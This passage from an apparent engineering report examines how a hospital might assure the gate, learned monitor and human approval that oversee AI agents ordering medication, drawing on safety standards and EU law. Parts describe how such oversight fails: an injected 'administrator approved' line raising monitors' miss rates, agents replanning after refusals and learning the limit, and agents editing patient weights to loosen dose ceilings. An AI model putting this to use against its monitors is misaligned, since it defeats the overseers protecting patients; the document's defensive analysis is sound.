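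### Credit for each layer

The target of 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ applies to the whole control plane, so the gate, the learned monitor and the doctor can meet it jointly. The process industries use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) for this, multiplying the demand rate by the pfd of each independent layer. According to the Process Improvement Institute (2011), a consultancy, a layer can be credited only if it is independent of the initiating event and of the other layers, capable of stopping the event, maintained, and validated at the pfd the analyst assigns to it.

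Anything other than a purpose-built safety function gets little credit for reducing risk. According to a presentation by HSE's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), IEC 61511 limits a plant's ordinary control system, including the operators' actions, to a risk reduction factor of less than 10, so its probability of failure on demand (pfd) counts as no better than 0.1. HSE usually also assumes 0.1 for an operator in a well-designed system. The learned monitor should get no more credit than this, because nobody can inspect how it produces its verdicts. The table shows how much risk reduction the gate must then provide.

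| Credit for the monitor | Credit for the doctor | What the gate may miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 in 182 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 in 912 |
| 0.1 | none | 1 in 1,825 |
| none | none | 1 in 18,250 |

The top row is probably wrong. If the doctor only looks closely when the monitor raises an alert, the two should be credited as one layer. If the gate wasn't developed to a safety standard, it too should get 0.1. Three layers at 0.1 would let through 1.8 harmful orders a year, eighteen times the tolerable number.

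The requirement that a layer be capable causes even more trouble. The gate has no rule for an order based on another patient's blood result, for example. Suppose 1 per cent of harmful orders, about 18 a year, are of kinds that no rule covers. The gate will pass all of them even if it has no bugs. With a full credit of 0.1 each for the monitor and the doctor, 0.18 a year will reach patients, or one every five and a half years, which is enough for the hospital to miss its target.

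Multiplication also assumes that the layers fail independently. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers cannot simply assume this, even of components developed separately. Here, the gate and the doctor may both rely on the same wrong weight. *LOPA*, a chemical engineering symposium paper, warns that the method's apparent simplicity can create a false sense of security.

### What the approving doctor is worth

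The Process Improvement Institute reports that some companies give human responders no credit in these analyses because human error rates on a site are so hard to estimate and measure. Its later guidance (Process Improvement Institute, 2026) says that LOPA still allows a human response as one layer in a scenario if the analyst finds it the best of the alternatives. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool that checks whether a response deserves a single credit of 0.1, including how long the operator needs to decide and act.

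The credit given to alarms can fall quickly when they are poorly managed. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* recommends a pfd of at least 0.5 unless the plant has reviewed its alarms and shown that they perform well. It rejects 0.1 for operators who face nuisance alarms and alarm floods and have no written response procedures, and suggests that no credit may be more appropriate.

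The approving doctor is probably in a worse position than those operators. Operators at least have an alarm to warn them that something is wrong, whereas the doctor sees only orders that have already passed the gate. This encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer proposes and stop looking for evidence against it. Suppose 5,000 orders a day go to 125 doctors, forty each, and that three of the day's five harmful orders are among them. If the gate misses 1 in 1,000 harmful orders, it will pass one to a doctor about once a year. An individual doctor, working every day, would see one about every 114 years. Nobody stays alert for something that rare, and improving the gate makes it rarer, so the doctor becomes even less likely to catch it.

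The doctor's credit also cannot exceed the share of harmful orders that doctors see. If two of the five daily demands never reach a doctor, the layer has a pfd of 0.46 even if doctors catch nine in ten of the rest. The hospital should start with no credit for approval and add some only if doctors do well in the hidden-overdose test.

### The demand rate is a guess

Every pfd in this calculation depends on the assumption that 1 order in 10,000 is harmful. The hospital could check this by having pharmacists review a random sample of proposals before they reach the gate. If the pharmacists found 3 harmful orders in 30,000, the estimate would be 1 in 10,000, but the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 1 to about 15 demands a day. The required pfd would then range from 1 in 3,800 to 1 in 53,000. The review would also miss any harm the pharmacists failed to recognise.

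A new model can suddenly make even a good estimate obsolete. HSE warns against assuming a constant relationship between accidents and time when technology changes. If an update raises the rate of harmful orders to 1 in 1,000, the required pfd falls to 5.5 × 10⁻⁶, below the standard's floor. The hourly target stays at 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, so a hospital that recorded only that target might not notice that its gate's pfd is now ten times too high.

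The demand rate may also depend on the control plane's own decisions, a problem that pressure valves don't have. The hospital's agents plan again after each refusal, and if an agent makes five attempts, the gate can fail up to five times. These attempts are not independent, because the agent learns something about where the limit lies from each refusal.

Retraining can mislead the hospital in the other direction. Suppose engineers use the gate's refusals to improve the agents, and harmful orders fall from 1,825 a year to 200. The orders that disappear are mostly the kind the gate already caught, so it may still miss one every ten years. An analyst who multiplies the new demand rate by the old pfd would predict one miss every 91 years. But if the gate still misses one every ten years, its pfd is now nine times worse, even though the gate itself has not changed.

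The hospital can limit some of this by suspending an agent after three refusals on one patient, counting refusals every day, and redoing the calculation if the count suddenly rises or falls. It should also base the target on the highest plausible number of demands, which was 15 a day in the pharmacists' sample.

Where nobody can establish a probability, aviation regulators set other kinds of requirements. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) exempts certain evacuation equipment from the usual probability analysis because too many factors can lead to an evacuation, and the FAA asks instead for particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations. The circumstances of some single brake failures also vary too much to analyse, so a rule limits the consequence by requiring that the aircraft can still stop within twice its normal braking distance. The hospital could similarly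 have the pharmacy release only one dose of any new order from an agent until a pharmacist has seen it. A first overdose would still be possible, but this limit would prevent a second from the same order, however many harmful orders the agents propose.

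## Which standards apply, and what they demand

The hospital now has a limit on how many harmful orders its gate may miss, and needs evidence that the gate stays within that limit. Engineers can estimate a valve's failure rate from how often similar valves have stuck, but they cannot do this for a program, because programs don't wear out. If the gate passes an overdose that its rules should have caught, the mistake has been there since somebody wrote or changed the code. Engineers call this a systematic failure, which ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) defines as a failure with a definite cause that only a change to the design, procedures, documents or the like can remove.

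Software standards therefore regulate how people develop a program. According to *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024), IEC 61508 and related standards prescribe a process model, methods and documents, and require a calculated failure probability for random faults. The inference that the prescribed methods lead to a low rate of software failure rests on engineering judgement. Developers who follow every method for SIL 3 have good reason to expect few failures, but they haven't measured how many harmful orders their gate misses.

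### Six standards for software and autonomous products

Nobody wrote these standards with AI control planes in mind, so the hospital has to borrow from several industries.

| Standard | Field | Edition | Grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508-3 | General | Second, 2010; third on its way | SIL 1 to SIL 4 (strictest) |
| DO-178C | Aircraft | 2011 | Level E to Level A (strictest) |
| ISO 26262, part 6 | Road vehicles | Second, 2018 | ASIL A to ASIL D (strictest) |
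| EN 50716 | Railways | 2023, replacing EN 50128 and EN 50657 | Basic integrity, then SIL 1 to SIL 4 |
| IEC 62304 | Medical devices | 2006, amended in 2015 | Class A to Class C (strictest) |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products | Third, 2023 | None |

IEC 61508-3 contains tables of techniques, each rated by SIL as highly recommended, recommended, neutral or not recommended. Developers who leave out a highly recommended technique have to justify the omission. For example, tests that run every branch of the code are recommended at SIL 1 and 2 and highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4. The standard also lists requirements for people who later modify the software and for tools such as compilers and test programs (IEC, 2010).

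The hospital should prefer the SIL 3 column, since it matches the gate's limit of 1 miss in 1,825 when only the monitor gets credit. The hospital should not let a supplier choose by the hourly target, which would lead to the least demanding column. The gate is a small program, so the extra work for SIL 3 should be manageable.

DO-178C sets objectives and leaves developers more freedom over how to meet them. The number of objectives depends on the worst effect a failure could have, rising from 26 at Level D to 71 at Level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft. Level B covers failures that could kill a few people on board, and is probably the closest match for a gate that lets an overdose through.

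DO-178C's central requirement is traceability. Developers link each system requirement to detailed software requirements, each of those to code, and each requirement to tests, and reviewers must be able to follow the links in both directions. Developers write the tests from the requirements, then measure structural coverage, meaning which parts of the code the tests ran. Suppose an engineer added a line that lets any order through for a dummy patient called "Test". No requirement mentions the line, so no test runs it, and the coverage measurement exposes it. The developers then have to remove it or account for it.

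The other standards add less, but some of it is useful to the hospital. ISO 26262 bases its grade on how severe the harm is, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could avert the harm. *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies* (2024) describes part 6 of the standard as setting how rigorous testing must be and how much documentation is needed. If the hospital borrowed this grading scheme, it would have to be careful about whether a person could avert the harm, because counting on the doctor to avert an overdose would lower the gate's grade.

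EN 50716 has rules for data that configures a general-purpose program, such as the track layout that adapts signalling software to one station. The hospital could apply them to its dose table.

IEC 62304 fits most directly if the gate is medical software. A gate whose failure could kill a patient belongs in Class C unless safeguards outside the software reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The gate's developers must document the architecture and detailed design, verify each unit and keep a risk file, but the standard sets no figure for code coverage. It also requires them to review the known faults of any bought-in software of unknown provenance. For a language model, the supplier has no list of wrong judgements comparable to the bug list it could publish for a database program.

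UL 4600 requires a safety case and lists many topics the case must address, but unlike the other standards, it prescribes no particular development techniques. It covers machine learning, which makes it attractive for the monitor, but it sets no tolerable level of risk, so the hospital would still need its own target.

### A small example of code coverage

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is the strictest coverage measure in common use. DO-178C requires it at Level A, and IEC 61508-3 highly recommends it at SIL 4. The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

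Suppose the gate releases an order if the dose is within the ceiling and either the drug is not on the high-risk list or a doctor has approved the order. These three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough.

| Test | Dose within ceiling | Drug off the high-risk list | Doctor has approved | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | release |
| 2 | no | yes | no | do not release |
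| 3 | yes | no | no | do not release |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | release |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the dose, and the verdict changes, so the dose alone can change the verdict. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the drug list, and tests 3 and 4 show it for the approval.

Branch coverage requires only that the decision come out each way once, so tests 1 and 2 would satisfy it. If a programmer reversed the approval check, the gate would release high-risk orders that no doctor has approved and hold those that a doctor has. Tests 1 and 2 would still pass, but test 3 would fail because the gate would release the order.

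MC/DC can't reveal a condition that is missing from the code. If the programmer forgot that the ceiling applies to the total dose over a period, these four tests would still cover all the existing code. Traceability would catch the omission if somebody had written the requirement down. Otherwise, the gate could meet every objective in DO-178C and still pass two 60 mg orders in place of one 120 mg order.

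### The revision of IEC 61508

A contract signed now should still cite the 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3. Voting on the third edition closes on 13 November 2026, according to the catalogue entry for IEC (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* forecasts publication early in 2027. A project that starts this autumn could finish under the new edition, so the contract should name an edition and state who pays for a move to the new one.

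Several changes to Part 3 affect the gate. They will add requirements for regression testing (repeating old tests after a change), for offline tools such as compilers, and for traceability across the whole software life cycle. While designing the architecture, developers must also look for ways the software can fail, which the second edition left to the later safety assessment. The draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), has an annex on systems configured by data and another on keeping programs on one computer from interfering with each other. The second annex matters if the gate shares a server with the learned monitor, which could use up the memory the gate needs.

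The revision does much less for AI. According to IEC (2026), Part 1 now clarifies how far it covers artificial intelligence, human factors and security, but its requirements on them are limited to the hazard and risk analysis, and it refers to outside guidance for the rest. It sets no requirements for deliberate attacks beyond that analysis and refers to security standards such as the IEC 62443 series. A hospital worried about hidden instructions in a referral letter therefore needs a security standard as well.

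### Why the learned monitor doesn't fit

Most of these demands suit the gate because people wrote its rules down before they wrote its code. The monitor learned from examples, so although its developers can require it to detect harmful orders, they cannot split that requirement into smaller ones and link each to a part of the network. Code coverage doesn't help either, because a neural network runs largely the same arithmetic on every input. One harmless order may execute nearly every line of the program without showing whether the monitor can recognise a harmful one.

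The 2024 technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 notes that mature safety standards do not deal with AI and that some forbid it. The report, published identically in India as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), sorts AI components into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I but need extra methods for Class II. For Class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk enough. One monitor can contain components from several classes. Its arithmetic libraries could be Class I, while its trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

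A second scale covers how the system uses the AI. If the monitor can hold an order without a person's decision, it is at usage level A1. If it only diagnoses and somebody else decides, it may be at A2. Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, such as AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. The hospital's ordering agents do this. They would be at level D, where existing safety concepts are enough, only if segregation left them with no influence on the safety function. Agents that plan again after a refusal are hard to place at that level.

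At every level except D, the scheme allows only offline training, during development. A monitor that keeps learning from the wards' orders would move away from the behaviour its developers tested, so the hospital should freeze each version and test the next one before it goes into service.

For AI that existing standards do not cover, TR 5469 divides the work into acquiring data, training the model and producing outputs. Developers define the properties they want at each stage, choose methods for them, derive acceptance criteria and justify all of this in an overall argument. For the monitor, one desired property might be that the data includes enough children's prescriptions. This gives the hospital an orderly way to collect evidence, but it does not provide a probability of failure.

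A technical report like TR 5469 also contains no mandatory requirements, as the testing company Nemko points out; it is only guidance. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440 (*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*), will contain some. The German standards body DIN, on its project page *Artificial intelligence*, describes part 1 as requirements to use alongside functional safety standards. Part 3, a set of examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

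ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the automotive standards to machine learning. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) observes that the standard shifts attention from the implementation to the data and tools. The standard also assumes that someone has already turned the tolerable risk for the whole vehicle into a performance target for the AI component, which the paper argues has not happened for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions. The hospital is slightly better off because its calculation gives the monitor a target of missing no more than one harmful order in ten. ISO/PAS 8800 could help the hospital organise the evidence for that figure, though it would be applying a car standard by analogy.

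TR 5469 also covers the arrangement that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, in which simpler conventional software guards the AI. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) argues that a monitor built from formal specifications can serve as an ISO 26262 safety mechanism, so that the safety case holds even when the AI fails without warning. But that argument relies on the monitor putting the system into a safe state, and the hospital has no safe state.

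### Certificates for organisations, and guidance

A supplier may answer questions about its gate by producing a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for an organisation's AI management system that covers policies, responsibilities, risk assessment and improvement, among other things. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the bodies that audit against it. The certificate is evidence that the supplier manages its AI work in an orderly way, but not that anybody tested this gate on an 80 mg order for a 58 kg patient.

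Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, explains the gap by separating four things that people often confuse: a governance objective, a technical control that serves it, a runtime guardrail that intervenes while the agent works, and evidence that the control ran and had an effect. An organisation can meet a governance framework while its agents have no meaningful runtime controls. Koch worked from public summaries of the ISO standards rather than their full text, so this claim is about their general design, but it fits the purpose of a management standard.

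To turn an objective into a control, Koch fills in seven items. For the hospital's dose ceiling they would be:

- **who acts:** the ordering agent;
- **action:** a change of dose;
- **what it affects:** the patient's active order;
- **condition:** the total dose is within 1 mg per kg;
- **decision:** allow or deny;
- **evidence:** a signed log entry with the dose, the weight and the verdict;
- **owner:** the medicines committee.

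The objective "patients receive appropriate treatment" fails the fourth item because nobody can write the condition as a definite rule. In Koch's example of a purchasing agent, a rule that purchases above 5,000 euros need a person's approval works well at runtime, but a requirement to rank suppliers fairly does not, so it goes to design reviews and audits. The method is a proposal illustrated with one made-up case, and nobody has yet shown that it makes deployments safer. The hospital can still use it to reject a weak claim. A log entry shows that the dose rule ran, but the reasons for choosing 1 mg per kg have to come from pharmacology.

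Government guidance is a third kind of document. On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released "Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services" with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance* describes its subject as the security risks of agentic AI and how to defend against them. The law firm A&O Shearman summarises two of its recommendations as building in security controls from the outset and starting with lower-risk tasks. For the hospital, the second would mean letting the agents reorder dressings before they change doses of blood thinners. The hospital should follow this advice, and an inspector might well ask why it had not, but the advice is no substitute for assessing the gate.

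### Is the control plane a "safety component" under EU law?

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on high-risk AI systems, including risk management, data quality, logging and human oversight. An AI system can qualify as high-risk by being a safety component. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, defines a safety component as a component of a product or of an AI system that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. A component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce such risks.

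In ordinary language this describes the whole control plane, but Article 6(1) sets further conditions. The component must itself be an AI system and must belong to a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as the law on medical devices. The product must also require a third-party conformity assessment. The learned monitor is an AI system, but the gate probably is not, because the Act's recitals exclude systems that only execute rules written by people.

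Whether the monitor meets the others depends on what the supplier sells. Software that informs decisions about treatment is usually a medical device that needs third-party assessment. If the agents and their control plane go on the market as such a device, the monitor is very likely a high-risk safety component. EU law regulates devices that a hospital makes for its own use more lightly, so the answer is less clear for a monitor built in-house. The Omnibus excludes AI used solely for purposes such as efficiency or quality control, unless its failure would endanger health and safety, so a supplier can't avoid the question by marketing the monitor as a convenience.

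The other route is a list of uses in Annex III. The list includes critical infrastructure, so it could cover a monitor that supervises agents running a power grid. According to DLA Piper, a law firm, duties for systems on that list apply from 2 December 2027, and those for safety components and products under Annex I from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament says the delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support measures are in place.

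The European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* in May 2026. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that they treat "safety component" as a term with its own meaning under the AI Act, so a definition in medical device law, for example, doesn't settle the question. The guidelines also cover agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose, so a supplier could not avoid high-risk classification by splitting the ordering work among several agents. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

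For high-risk medical devices, assessors will check the AI Act's requirements as part of the procedure under the device law. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where it will limit overlapping duties. The hospital should ask its supplier now who will count as the provider under the Act, because the provider bears most of the duties. The later dates postpone only the legal duties, and an overdose could still harm a patient in 2026.

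### What a vendor may claim

Regulators such as the FAA approve software only in its role in a particular system, so the final claim has to be about that system. Borrowing from these standards is still useful, because IEC 61508 has a procedure for individual parts that saves each buyer from starting from nothing.

A developer can offer a "compliant item", which Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025) describes as a component that other sectors can reuse, often after an outside body has assessed it. The item has a systematic capability, a grade from SC 1 to SC 4 for how well its development guarded against systematic failures. A SIL applies to a complete safety function, from the weight reading to the pharmacy's response. The weakest element generally limits the whole function, so an SC 3 gate that relies on an ordinary database for the weight does not give the hospital a SIL 3 function.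 Sales brochures often blur this distinction, which the third edition clarifies.

A compliant item comes with a safety manual that lists the conditions for its use, and the 2025 draft has a section on justifying the manual's claims. A proper claim for the gate, including the conditions the hospital must meet as buyer, might read: "Version 4.2 denies any order whose total daily dose exceeds the configured ceiling for the recorded weight, and responds within 200 milliseconds on the listed hardware. We developed it to SC 3. The buyer must ensure that agents cannot edit the weight, that no order reaches the pharmacy by another route, and that a pharmacist has checked the dose table."

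"SIL 3 certified AI safety platform" is not a proper claim, because it does not specify a safety function and would seem to cover the learned monitor. The vendor also cannot state how many patients the gate will protect, because that depends on the wards. The table lists what the hospital can use for each part of the control plane and what it still has to establish itself.

| Part | Usable standard | Remaining gap |
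|---|---|---|
| Gate program | IEC 61508-3 at SIL 3; DO-178C for traceability and coverage; IEC 62304 if it is medical software | The program may correctly enforce a wrong or incomplete rule |
| Dose tables and drug lists | EN 50716 on configuration data; the data annex in the new IEC 61508-3 | Whether the figures are right for the patients |
| Learned monitor | TR 5469, then TS 22440; ISO/PAS 8800 by analogy; UL 4600 for the safety case | No accepted way to get from good development to a miss rate |
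| Gateway and credentials | IEC 62443 and the ISO/IEC 27000 family | Security evidence gives no probability of failure on demand |
| Approving doctor and duty pharmacist | Hazard analysis under IEC 61508-1, including human factors | Whether they notice a dangerous order when busy |
| Stop switch and manual fallback | IEC 61508 for the switch | No safe state, so staff must be able to prescribe by hand |
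| Log | Traceability under IEC 61508-3; Koch's method for naming evidence and owners | A complete log can record a harmful approval |
| The organisation | ISO/IEC 42001; the joint agencies' guidance | Neither one assesses this gate on these wards |

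## Designing the control plane so that its claims can be shown

Because existing standards fit the gate far better than the learned monitor, the hospital should design the control plane so that its most important claims depend only on the gate. The gate must then be small, simple and separate enough that nothing the agents or the monitor do can change its verdicts. Engineers in computer security, safety and control have all used this rule and have found its limits.

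### A small part that carries the claim

The security version dates from 1972, when James Anderson wrote a planning study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different clearances to share a computer. Nobody could check the entire operating system, so Anderson proposed putting every access decision in one mechanism, the reference monitor. The system must invoke the monitor on every access, no program can be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely. Engineers call an implementation of the monitor a security kernel.

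The hospital's gate can fail each requirement even if its code has no bugs. An agent working in a doctor's open browser session bypasses the gate, and an agent that can edit patients' weights can tamper with its verdicts. A supplier who adds a chat window for pharmacists and a plug-in for every ward may end up with a gate too large to analyse. Even a small gate relies on an operating system, a compiler and a patient database. These belong to its trusted computing base, the parts whose correctness is assumed rather than shown.

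In "Kernels for Safety?" (1989), John Rushby concluded that the idea partly carries over from security to safety. A kernel controls which operations the rest of the software can carry out, so it can guarantee that certain bad things never happen, however badly the rest behaves. It can't guarantee that the rest does anything useful. In the hospital, a gate can therefore support a claim about harmful orders (H-1) but not a claim that every patient has the orders they need (H-2).

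In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001), a complex controller normally runs the machine while a simple, well-understood one stands by. A decision module switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller could not recover. For example, a drone that needs 30 metres to stop has to switch at least 30 metres before a fence. Engineers verify the simple controller and the switch, and can then tolerate errors in the complex controller. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller used the control laws of the older 747. The general pattern is called runtime assurance.

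The hospital has the switch, but its fallback is a busy pharmacist rather than a simple controller. The equivalent of the 30 metres here is time. If a pharmacist needs 45 minutes to sort out a refused insulin order, the agents have to submit insulin orders at least 45 minutes before the dose is due. A later order needs an immediate alert, because even a correct refusal can then hurt the patient by delaying the dose.

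### What a gate can enforce

Fred Schneider's basic result on enforcement, published in 2000, is that monitors that watch a program run can enforce only safety properties (as summarised in Ray, 2026, *What Can Be Enforced?*). A safety property is a rule whose every breach shows in a finite history and cannot be repaired by anything that happens later. "The total dose never exceeds the ceiling" is a safety property. So is "no purchase exceeds 5,000 euros", because the term also covers rules whose breach injures nobody. "Every patient eventually gets a medication review" is not a safety property, because however long a patient has waited, the review might still happen tomorrow.

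A deadline turns the last rule into a safety property, because the rule has definitely been broken once 24 hours pass without a review. The gate still can't enforce it, since refusing orders doesn't make a doctor do the review, so the hospital needs an alarm for this rule.

Ray gives a related example from payments, where a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. A monitor could enforce this rule if it could hold payments back until their confirmations arrived. A gate that has to decide before each irreversible payment can't enforce it. If the gate allows the payment, it can't recall the money when no confirmation comes, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop one that would have been confirmed. The practical solution is usually to reverse the order. The hospital can have the gate accept a dose change only after the agent has booked the follow-up blood test.

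Ray's first theorem applies to gates that decide before an irreversible action. Such a gate can stop every breach of a rule without ever interfering with an agent that complies if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate can store enough of the past to recognise an action that would complete a breach. For a daily spending cap, a running total for each recipient and a trustworthy clock are enough.

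The theorem assumes the facts that reach the gate are correct, so it does not help the 58 kg patient whose record lists 80 kg. It also assumes that blocking an action has no outside effect. That is a fair simplification for many payments, but if the gate blocks a patient's 120 mg order, the patient may still need some dose that night.

The hospital will also want to check its rules before loading them, for example to find one that can never block anything. Ray proves that no program can do this for every set of rules if the rules can raise, lower and test for zero two counters. A program can do it if counters only go up, each patient's totals stay separate, and the rules compare each total only with fixed numbers.

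The dose ceiling depends on the patient's weight. A trusted component could convert each dose into a percentage of that ceiling, so that the gate compares a running total with a fixed limit of 100. For an 80 kg patient, an order of 60 mg is 75 per cent, so the gate would refuse a second such order within the same period. Cancelled orders are harder to handle. If the gate subtracts them, its counter goes down and the rule no longer belongs to the class that Ray shows to be analysable. If it doesn't subtract them, it may refuse a replacement that the patient needs. A hospital that wants to analyse its rules could leave cancelled doses in the total and have a pharmacist clear the resulting refusals.

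### Rules that need judgement

No field in the record shows whether a drug suits a patient, so the hospital relies on a learned monitor, which can miss harmful orders or block harmless ones. Ray's second group of results covers gates that rely on a fallible judge of this kind. For a fixed stream of orders and a given amount of information, each miss rate has a lowest possible false-block rate, which no combination of monitors using the same information can beat. Running three monitors on the same order text may bring the hospital closer to this limit, but only better information can lower it.

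One of Ray's experiments shows how much a monitor's performance can depend on the information it receives. Ray built 123 pairs of tool calls that were identical except that the instruction came from the user in one and from untrusted tool output in the other. A monitor given only the action could do no better than chance. When monitors were also given the source of the instruction, a 7-billion-parameter model scored the unauthorised call as more suspicious in 96.7 per cent of pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in 56.1 per cent, and a half-billion-parameter model remained at 50 per cent.

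In another experiment, 23 models rated how suspicious 97 legitimate tasks and 35 attack goals were, all taken from AgentDojo, a security test for agents. The chance that a model rated a random attack goal as more suspicious than a random legitimate task ranged from 66 to 86 per cent. Ray then used half the examples to set each model's blocking threshold and the other half to check it. This method, conformal calibration, should keep the average miss rate below a chosen limit if the harmful examples resemble those the monitor will meet in use.

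With a limit of 5 per cent, the method set all 23 models to block everything. Sample size alone would explain this. Half of the 35 harmful examples is 17 or 18, and the standard method needs at least 19 to guarantee a 5 per cent limit, even for a model that misses none. With a limit of 10 per cent, Google's Gemma-2-9B missed 1 per cent of the attacks but blocked 78 per cent of the legitimate tasks. The hospital gives its monitor credit for missing no more than one harmful order in ten. If the monitor met that limit with the same false-block rate as Gemma, it would hold about 39,000 of the 50,000 orders a day. The test items were short instructions rather than drug orders, so this figure may not apply to the hospital. Even so, a supplier who quotes a miss rate should have to quote the false-block rate with it.

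The promise also fails if somebody manipulates what the monitor reads. Ray added to the items one 16-token text claiming that an administrator had already approved the action. With the threshold fixed, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 models, and the results for the other three were inconclusive. A referral letter could contain a similar line about the chief pharmacist. That line wouldn't affect the gate, which checks the approvals database and doesn't read the letter.

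### When a refusal changes the next request

Everything so far assumes that the gate's decisions don't affect the orders, but the hospital's agents plan again after a refusal, so their orders change. Ray constructs two systems that behave identically when nothing blocks them and whose monitors have identical error rates. After a block, one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. No amount of data from ungated runs can distinguish them. A monitor's score on last year's orders therefore can't establish how well it will work with the hospital's agents.

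To measure the effect, Ray ran an agent through 949 episodes without a gate and again with each of two gates built on learned monitors.

| | Attacks that succeeded | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 45 (4.7%) | none | 25.4% |
| Gate with a 7-billion-parameter monitor | 30 (3.2%) | 12% | 24.3% |
| Gate with a 3-billion-parameter monitor | 4 (0.4%) | 78% | 18.0% |

The stricter gate clearly reduced attacks, though mostly by blocking nearly everything. The more lenient gate's improvement was not statistically significant. In a separate run of 389 matched tasks, the lenient gate prevented 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 22 others succeeded only when it was present. For the stricter gate, the figures were 34 and 5. Ray takes the new attacks as proof that blocking changes what the agent does next. Some of them could be ordinary variation between runs,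 if the agent doesn't respond identically each time.

A gate that uses its own history can do better than one with a single fixed threshold. Ray calculated a two-step example with retries, comparing policies under the same 5 per cent limit on unsafe episodes. The penalty for needless blocks was 0.551 for a policy that used everything seen so far and 1.137 for one with a fixed threshold. This is only a toy model, but it supports the hospital's plan to suspend an agent after three refusals on one patient, since the third attempt deserves more suspicion than the first.

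### Dividing up the hospital's rules

With these results the hospital can go through its rules and decide which part of the control plane should carry each one.

| Rule | Facts needed | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Total dose stays within the ceiling | Dose, weight, earlier orders | Gate |
| No drug that the record lists as an allergy | Coded allergies, table of drug families | Gate |
| A doctor approves a high-risk order before release | Signed approval for that order | Gate |
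| No orders from an agent after a pharmacist halts it | Time of the halt | Gate |
| Every patient has an insulin order on time | Dose schedule, clock | Nobody by blocking; an alarm and a person |
| The drug suits this patient's illness | The whole clinical picture | Learned monitor and doctor, with errors |

The allergy rule works only for allergies that staff have recorded in a form the gate can check. If the record lists penicillin and an agent orders amoxicillin, the gate needs a table that identifies amoxicillin as a penicillin. If a nurse has typed "rash after some antibiotic, years ago", only the monitor or a person can interpret it. An empty allergy field may mean the patient has no allergies or that nobody asked, so the gate should send the order to a pharmacist instead of treating the empty field as "none".

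Some rules can move up the table if the hospital changes what an agent has to submit. The dose increase based on the blood result from the next bed seemed to need the monitor. But if each order has to cite the blood result it relies on, the gate can compare the patient number on the result with the one on the order. If this check caught half of the 18 harmful orders a year that no rule covered, and the monitor and the doctor each got the generous credit of 0.1, about 0.09 a year would reach patients, just under the tolerable 0.1. The benefit of spending the same work on a better monitor would be much harder to quantify.

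### A gate on the market

Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, follows this pattern. AWS announced its general release on 3 March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*). Agents call their tools through a gateway, and a policy engine allows each call only if some rule permits it and no rule forbids it. A gateway with an empty rule set therefore blocks every call.

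AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that AWS treats the language model as untrusted because it doesn't reliably distinguish commands from data. AWS therefore puts enforcement outside both the agent and the tools, and calls the result a single checkpoint that the model can't circumvent. That claim covers only traffic that goes through the gateway, so the hospital still has to find and close the other routes.

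AWS has formally proved properties of Cedar, the language in which customers write the rules. It left loops and stored state out of the language, so identical requests always get the same verdict and a program can analyse the rules as logic. AWS says this analysis finds rules that permit nothing or everything, and shows whether a new version is more permissive than the old one. In AWS's example, an edit that looks like an extra restriction allows an order of 73 limited-edition items that the previous rules would have blocked. The hospital could run such a comparison before each change, but it would not show that a ceiling of 10 mg per kg should have been 1 mg per kg.

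The same post separates facts by where they come from. In a rule about discounts, the customer's tier comes from a login token that the model can't alter, while the quantity comes from the model's own request. If the hospital wrote its dose rule carelessly, the patient's weight would also come from the agent's request, and the agent could set its own maximum dose by changing the weight.

One way to prevent this is to use rules that check a session's history. AWS released such rules in August 2026 with Dogwood, a new language that extends Cedar. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the engine records the events of each session and checks new requests against them. One rule in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* allows a transfer only to an account that a lookup returned within the past hour. Another makes each approval valid for a single transfer. The hospital could similarly require the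 weight in an order to match one that the patient record returned for that patient.

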